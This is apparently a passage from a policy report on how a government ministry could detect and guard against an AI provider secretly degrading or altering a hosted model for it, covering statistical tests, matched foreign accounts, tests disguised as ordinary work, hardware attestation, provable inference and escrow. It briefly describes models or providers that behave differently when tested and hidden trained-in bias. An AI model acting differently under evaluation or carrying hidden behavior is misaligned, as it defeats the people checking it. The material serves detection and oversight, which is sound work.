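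Frequent testing creates false alarms. A ministry that ran a test every day at the usual 5% threshold would get about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes monitoring that accumulates evidence over time using e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. In the standard approach, the monitor multiplies the scores as they arrive. If the service stays the same, the running product has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

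### Matched accounts in different countries

To test whether a provider is currently treating one country differently, the ministry can send many prompts from its own account while a partner abroad sends the same prompts at the same time from an account that the provider doesn't associate with the ministry. Both use the same model name, settings and language. A grader who doesn't know which account each answer came from then scores them all.

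This design doesn't need a copy of the model, and it can detect interference that began before the ministry started testing. But if the provider has changed the model for everyone, both accounts get the same bad answers and the comparison won't detect the change. The ministry should therefore also store its answers and compare them over time.

Even a clear difference between the accounts may have an innocent cause. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the same model name can refer to different configurations depending on the time, user, region and account type, for ordinary reasons such as a staged rollout.

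| Innocent cause | How it could look like targeting | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | One account gets a new version days before the other | Send the prompts in pairs, minutes apart, and repeat over several weeks |
| Regional servers | Hardware, software or local legal filters differ | Add accounts in neighboring countries that use the same servers |
| Language | The model is weaker in the ministry's language | Send the same text in the same language from every account |
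| Randomness | One account happens to get worse answers | Compare two accounts in the same country first |
| Account type | A government plan has other limits or safeguards | Use the same plan and settings on both sides |

Comparing one ministry account with one control is not enough, because companies often test new features on randomly chosen customers. If the ministry's account does worse, it may just have landed in the wrong test group, and thousands of prompts would only confirm that the two accounts differ. More accounts make such a coincidence less likely. If chance alone decided the order, all three accounts in one country would do worse than all three elsewhere one time in 20. With five accounts on each side, this would happen one time in 252.

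The ministry can also connect to its own account from abroad to test whether the worse answers depend on the account or the location. If the answers are still worse, regional servers are an unlikely cause.

Prompts on neutral subjects are another control. Suppose summaries of tariff agreements omit an important clause 27% of the time for the ministry and 19% for the foreign accounts, while summaries of chemistry articles do so 20% and 19% of the time. The gap is 8 points on tariffs and 1 point on chemistry. A slower or older server would probably have made both kinds of summary worse, so the extra 7 points suggest that the ministry's additional omissions depend on the subject.

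The hardest part may be finding control accounts that the provider can't link to the ministry. Anthropic traced Chinese companies through resellers and thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a few accounts opened under invented names would probably not fool a determined provider. They might also break its terms of service. A foreign university or an allied government that already uses the model for its own work would be a better partner. None of the published audits described above compared matched accounts across countries, so the rate of false alarms in practice is unknown.

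### Why a small target needs a focused test

A targeted change is hard to find mainly because ordinary requests dilute it. Suppose a provider makes a model's code worse for one ministry, raising the share of flawed answers from 19% to 27.2%, the rates CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1. The gap is 8.2 percentage points if the change affects every request, but only 0.82 points if it affects a tenth of them.

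With the usual 5% false alarm rate, a test has 80% power when the true gap is 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Kaplan uses the same rule. For two flaw rates p₁ and p₂, each side of the comparison, or arm, therefore needs about

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers. For 19% and 19.82%, this is 7.84 × 0.3128 / 0.0082², or about 36,500.

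| Share of requests affected | Average rise in flaws | Answers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.2 points | 410 |
| 50% | 4.1 points | 1,550 |
| 10% | 0.82 points | 36,500 |
| 1% | 0.082 points | 3.6 million |
| 0.03% | 0.0025 points | 4 billion |

Each tenfold drop in the share of traffic affected makes the required test nearly a hundred times as large. The last row uses the share that Anthropic expected its hidden Fable 5 safeguards to affect. Random sampling has no realistic chance of finding a change that rare.

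A ministry could afford 36,500 answers per arm, since at one cent each the two arms would cost $730. But a larger sample reduces only chance variation, and a gap of 0.82 points could easily have another cause. Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, although some of that was probably chance. A statistically significant difference in a test of this size might therefore be real but due entirely to the hardware.

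Testing the likely targets separately is far better. Suppose the ministry divides its work into ten subjects of equal size, and the affected tenth of requests all fall within one of them. The gap within that subject is the full 8.2 points. With ten comparisons, the usual correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the number of answers needed per arm from 410 to about 700. Testing all ten subjects then takes about 7,000 answers per arm instead of 36,500, and also shows which subject is affected. If the ministry has good reason to suspect one subject from the start, 410 answers per arm are enough.

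Sending the same prompts from both accounts can further reduce the number of answers needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts then cancel out. However, the 8.2-point effect may be exaggerated, and detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many answers.

### Tests that look like ordinary work

A provider that recognized a test could answer it honestly and keep misleading the ministry the rest of the time. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their test, which sends the model the prompt "x" every hour and hardly resembles normal use. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools. The small model passed on the prompts used to train it but failed on new ones, so a ministry should keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

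The ministry's own past requests are the best source of realistic prompts because they contain the subjects, names and document formats likely to trigger a targeted change. Staff can change the details and mix the tests into the day's normal requests, keeping to about the office's usual volume. A control account abroad should have a plausible reason to ask the same questions. A trade institute's account used for studying tariffs would attract less attention than one that only summarizes another country's draft treaties.

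Realistic tests also expose more of the ministry's work to the provider. A prompt based on a confidential negotiating position could do more harm than the interference it was meant to find. The ministry can base its prompts on published agreements, or invented ones with the same structure, and keep its most sensitive work off the hosted service.

If a test finds a statistically significant difference, the ministry should repeat it with new prompts and new accounts before accusing anyone. Wang and colleagues warn that such a difference is not proof of misconduct. The ministry should keep every prompt and answer, along with the time, account, settings and reported model version.

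## Verification and protection that need the provider's cooperation or a local copy

A statistical test can show that a ministry's answers have changed, but not which model wrote them. A provider can let customers verify which model its servers are running. A ministry can also keep a model on machines the provider can't reach. Both options have drawbacks, and neither reveals a bias the developer had already trained into the model.

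### How attestation works

Attestation is a hardware-backed cryptographic statement of which software and model a computer is running. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash completely.

Suppose a provider publishes the fingerprints of its server software, system prompt and weights. When a server starts, a protected part of its processor fingerprints what the machine has loaded and signs the results with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The ministry's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the fingerprints with the published ones. Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that the basic version of this procedure covers only the machine's initial state. If the server loads the weights later, the approved software must fingerprint them too and add the result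 to a log that the software can't rewrite.

The last step ties the answer to the model. The signed report includes a public key that the server created at startup. The ministry uses this key to encrypt its request, so only the attested machine can read it, and the answer returns over the same protected connection. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design, works this way and attests both the main processor and the graphics processor that runs the model.

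Providers can use the same check to protect their secrets. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which the provider verifies the machine's attestation before releasing the key that decrypts the model's weights. A company could therefore run a closed model in a foreign data center without giving anyone there a usable copy.

### What a matching fingerprint proves

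A ministry can calculate the correct fingerprint of an open-weight model from its own download, but for a closed model it has to accept the provider's figure. Imamura points out that a closed-model customer learns only that "something with this digest" is running, not what it does. If the approved weights favor the provider's home country in tariff disputes, attestation will confirm that the ministry is getting those weights but won't reveal the bias.

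A match still makes it harder to target one customer. If a ministry in Brasília and a bank in Boston see the same fingerprints, they are using the same weights, and the same hidden instructions if the fingerprints cover those too. The provider would have to put the bias into everyone's copy and rely on the content of requests to trigger it, so any other customer might discover it by accident.

Identical software can still contain a rule that treats some accounts differently, so someone has to inspect it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles the harder AI requests from the company's phones and computers, addresses this problem more thoroughly than most systems. Apple records the fingerprint of every software version in a public log, where it can't remove entries unnoticed, and its devices send data only to servers that match the log. Requests carry no user identity, and another company's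 relay hides the address they came from, so Apple's equipment can't steer one person's requests to a chosen server. Apple designed this to stop attackers from stealing a particular user's data, but it would also obstruct a provider that wanted to give a particular user worse answers, unless the text of the request identified that user, for example by naming a ministry.

Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new log entry. Outsiders would know immediately that something had changed, but a harmful version could influence a trade negotiation before they could read it.

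Imamura proposes running automated audits inside secure hardware, so that a developer can prove the result without revealing the file being audited. In principle, a ministry could use this to test a closed model's exact weights with its own questions about tariffs. So far, Imamura has tried the method only with a tool that scans Python code for security flaws. A developer could run many audits and show customers only the good results, so customers need to specify the audit in advance. Auditors in laboratory tests often miss narrow traits, so a clean result would be only weak evidence that a model has none.

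Customers must also trust the chip makers. *OpenPcc* faults Apple's original design because Apple both ran the service and vouched for the hardware. When Apple extended the system to Google's data centers in 2026, it required at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for the most sensitive components, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The chips come from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, which are all American companies, so the arrangement protects a state worried about Washington less than it protects an ordinary iPhone user.

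### Cost, availability and failures

The secure mode slows models only modestly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100, with and without the secure mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it fell by 15%, and the first word arrived 9% later. Models that run across dozens of processors may slow down more.

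Availability is a bigger obstacle. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a confidential service on Microsoft's Azure cloud that publishes a policy naming the approved model, runtime and system prompt, which is close to what a ministry would need. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian company Cohere offers single-customer installations on secure hardware and plans to open its serving software to outside auditors. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), OpenAI began testing a "private inference" service with a few customers on November 25 and has not announced a price. Anthropic has described a design, but *OpenPcc* found that Anthropic had published neither the programs nor their source code.

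Most of these services promise that the provider can't read the customer's data, which is a different goal from proving which model answered. Such privacy would still help a dependent state by removing much of the surveillance value of a hosted model. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, notes that a subpoena can't force a provider to hand over requests it can't read.

Smaller companies already sell attested access to open-weight models, and two of them had serious security failures in November 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces one to a server that Phala had left in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other company, NEAR AI, an attacker got in through a route for updating a model's weights, which NEAR had never protected with a password, and ran malicious code inside the secure machine. The machine was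 running the approved software, as attested, but that software was vulnerable.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath these services, from 2025. Volunteers do most of the checking. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed an encryption flaw at the reseller Venice that would have let an insider read customers' answers. A foreign ministry should ask who has inspected the software, because a valid certificate gives little assurance if nobody competent has read the code.

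### Pinned versions, update logs and proofs

Version pinning is a simpler protection, in which the customer selects a dated version of a model and keeps using it until the customer has tested the next one. Microsoft lists dated versions of OpenAI's models but warns that it will itself upgrade every deployment of a preview model. Pinning also keeps only the model's name constant. During two months of monitoring, configuration codes changed even for OpenAI models with a fixed date.

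A signed, public update log like Apple's is stronger because customers can detect an unannounced version. It also preserves evidence. If a ministry later doubts an answer and has saved its attestation, it can demand the file with that fingerprint, and the provider can't substitute another.

Verifiable inference relies on mathematical proof instead of trust in the chip. The provider commits to a model, then supplies a proof that this model produced a given answer. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* put the slowdown from such proofs at several orders of magnitude. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the prototype as a way to catch secret substitutions by resellers or attackers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference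 prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the resources needed for an ordinary answer.

That is too expensive for every request but might be affordable for spot checks. Suppose the provider must prove any past answer that the ministry picks at random. If it altered a fraction f of the answers, the number of proofs n needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one satisfies

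(1 − f)^n = 0.05

For f = 10%, n is 29, and for f = 0.03%, as with the hidden Fable 5 safeguards, n is about 10,000. If each proof cost 95 times as much as a one-cent answer, 10,000 proofs would cost about $9,500. A statistical comparison would need billions of answers. The provider would have to store enough data to prove old answers, and each proof would have to cover the whole input, or a hidden instruction could go undetected. Like attestation, the proofs would not detect bias already present in the committed weights.

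### Four ways to supply a model

| Arrangement | Guards against denial? | Degradation? | Conditioning? | Covert alteration? | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | No | No | No | No | Nothing in capability or upkeep |
| In-country cloud region | Slightly | No | No | Only with attestation | Some choice of models and scale |
| Disconnected installation | Until a license, key or machine fails | Yes, between updates | Yes, between renewals | Only changes made after delivery | Newest models; money for hardware, staff and testing |
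| Open weights run locally | Yes, for the copy it holds | Yes | Yes, after download | Only changes made after download | Some capability; money for hardware, staff and testing |

A regional service mostly gives customers a promise about where their requests are processed. Microsoft lets its cloud customers choose processing in one region, within a larger "data zone", or anywhere in the world. It says all three options can perform the same operations but differ substantially in price, scale and performance. It opened an Asia-Pacific zone in July, along with the general release of GPT-5.6, so restricting location need not mean a long wait for new models (Microsoft, 2026). But a zone can span several countries, and an American company still runs it.

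A disconnected installation protects a ministry much better, but few foreign governments can get one with a leading closed model. The Pentagon has Claude Gov, and Microsoft sells a version of its cloud that can run offline for a limited time. France has an easier option in Mistral, a French company. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* reports that the French defense ministry has hired Mistral to build an "AI brain" on French servers. A buyer should ask whether the weights are encrypted and the provider has to release the key again when the machine restarts, because the provider could then refuse.

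Running open weights locally gives the most control, and it sacrifices less capability than it used to. Reiners considers Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. The best American model had only a narrow lead in March 2026, which supports the claim that they are comparable. But the claim overstates their ability in specialized work, because no model that a ministry could download in June could replace Mythos 5.

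The hardware is expensive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 needs at least 70 of them, or 18 if its weights are compressed to four bits each. Assuming each costs $2 an hour to own and run, the smaller cluster costs about $315,000 a year before salaries. Phala's *Private Inference* lists a related model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token summary of a 5,000-token document costs 2 cents, so the ministry would need almost 16 million summaries a year before its own cluster was cheaper.

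A small state would therefore pay mainly for security. It could lower the cost by sharing a cluster among ministries, or by keeping only a smaller model for emergencies. It would also have to test each new version.

### Guarantees, notice and escrow

Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access to American AI, but a promise from one administration might not bind the next. To be convincing, a guarantee would have to limit the use of confidential letters like the one in June, preferably by law. It should also specify quality, since a country could keep its access and still receive a worse version than American customers get.

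*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, examines a bargain in which the United States offers assured access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and security. The memo draws on a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held five days after the June order. The best objection, which the memo acknowledges, is that many governments don't regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust such assurances matter less than what each side could do to the other. The bargain looks most workable for countries with something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It offers little to countries with nothing to trade, which are also the easiest to coerce. Many of those countries also worry more about jobs and development than about the catastrophic risks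 that the safety commitments would address.

A notice period would remove much of the leverage of a sudden cutoff, because a ministry that uses an ordinary API may need only weeks to switch to a replacement. The notice has to come from the provider's government, since a company must obey an order that takes effect immediately, even if its contract promises notice. The US sanctions on Alfa-Bank are a precedent. They gave companies a month to wind down their business with the bank, although Microsoft didn't use that time.

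Under an escrow agreement, the provider would deposit its weights with a neutral party, who would release them if the service stopped. A later order could not easily undo this once the copy was abroad. But sending weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a prompt is, so Washington could block the deposit. Providers would also fear theft. OPAQUE, a security company, has proposed an open standard that would lock weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Whoever controls the list of approved machines could also stop the model from running, so the escrow agent would have to hold that power.

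OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a partial precedent for audit rights. OpenAI is letting four outside groups, including Apollo Research and METR, work on site to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. None of the four groups represents a foreign government, and the announced scope does not include unequal treatment of countries. But the program weakens the objection that no provider could safely admit outsiders. A group of customer states could ask for their own assessor, with the right to see which rules apply to their accounts.

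Just Security proposes formal agreements modeled on the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries created after the 1973 oil crisis. The agency's members hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supplies fail. An AI version might hold spare computing capacity and tested open-weight models. Members would have to replace and retest the models regularly because, unlike oil, they become outdated.

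### The dispute over sovereignty

Tanner and colleagues, writing for Brookings and a Brussels think tank, treat AI sovereignty as a spectrum. They think almost no country can control everything from minerals to applications, so they recommend "managed interdependence", which means identifying where a country depends on others, spreading purchases among suppliers and partners, and writing portability into contracts. This fits the economics, in which even a modest second supplier removes much of a hegemon's power. But the choice of partners matters, because a country that buys from three American companies is still exposed to one government. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings and would benefit if countries kept buying abroad, though Brookings says its donors do not influence its findings.

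The US State Department is far more hostile to sovereignty. According to Reiners, its under secretary Jacob Helberg dismissed Europe's technological ambitions in a blog post as backward and counterproductive. That side does have a serious argument, since Clayton and colleagues calculate that countries end up poorer when each builds its own alternatives out of fear of coercion. Reiners replies that Helberg never addressed why Europe wants alternatives. Washington relaxed chip controls on China in 2025 because it expected restrictions to help Huawei, so officials evidently understand that cutoffs create competitors.

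In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), Cristina Caffarra argues against the idea that Europe should open its factories and industrial data to American models in exchange for secure access and a share of the profits. Bargaining power depends on having an alternative, Caffarra argues, and a factory built around one company's model and cloud no longer has one. Caffarra adds that contracts won't hold once circumstances change, and that Europe heard similar promises from the owners of search engines and app stores, who then took most of the gains.

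That argument is persuasive for deep integration with a single supplier, but less so for a model rented through an API, which a customer can replace. Caffarra also relies on open-weight models having narrowed the gap, and many of the best are Chinese. Europe could run them without Beijing's permission, but it would depend on Chinese companies to keep releasing new ones and on its own ability to find any hidden behavior those companies had trained into the old ones.

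Joint purchasing could give middle powers more bargaining power. According to the Stanford memo, a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware is viable only if a coalition agrees on common standards and pools its buying. The memo predicts that Washington would respond with separate offers to individual members, a tactic that theory also predicts a hegemon would use to break up such a group. The EU and Canada have begun to explore this kind of cooperation. The memo lists minerals, cheap energy, large markets and valuable local data as sources of counter-leverage, but warns that a country may be able to threaten to withhold them only once before providers find another source.

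### Documents and insiders

Neither tests nor attestation can show why a provider changed a model. The evidence of intent is in emails, configuration records, change requests and official letters, which the provider and the government hold.

Leaks exposed Crypto AG's owners and the NSA's part in Dual_EC_DRBG. A leak from an AI company might come sooner, because a hidden rule for one country would pass through shared code and several engineers' hands. But whistleblower protections offer little help in this case. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, protects certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers about catastrophic risks, and a slanted treaty summary for a foreign ministry is unlikely to qualify. An engineer who gave a classified order to a foreign government could go to prison.

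Lawsuits force companies and officials to disclose documents and testify under oath. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put internal memos, messages and sworn technical statements on the public record within months, because the provider and the government were opponents. If they had cooperated against a third country, neither would have sued, and the harmed ministry would have had to bring a case itself. American law lets foreign litigants ask a US court for evidence to use in cases at home, but judges can refuse, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep documents out of court.

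Published orders are the best evidence where they exist. The EU lists the banks it sanctions, and the press obtained Commerce's confidential letters to Anthropic within weeks. Anthropic was free to tell its customers about the June order, but it might not be free to disclose a future one. US agencies can forbid companies to disclose national security demands for customer records, and surveillance directives under the law behind PRISM are also secret. Those powers cover the collection of information and probably could not compel a company to alter a model's answers. China's National Intelligence Law also requires organizations to keep secret what they know of state intelligence work.

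A ministry can write some protection into its contract before any dispute begins. It can require the provider to keep records of every rule that applies to the ministry's account, to report government orders as soon as the law allows, and to certify every quarter that it has received no order to change the service. If the certificates stop arriving, the ministry has a warning, and the provider may not have violated a gag order by staying silent. American law is unsettled on whether a court could force a provider to keep signing the certificate after it became false.
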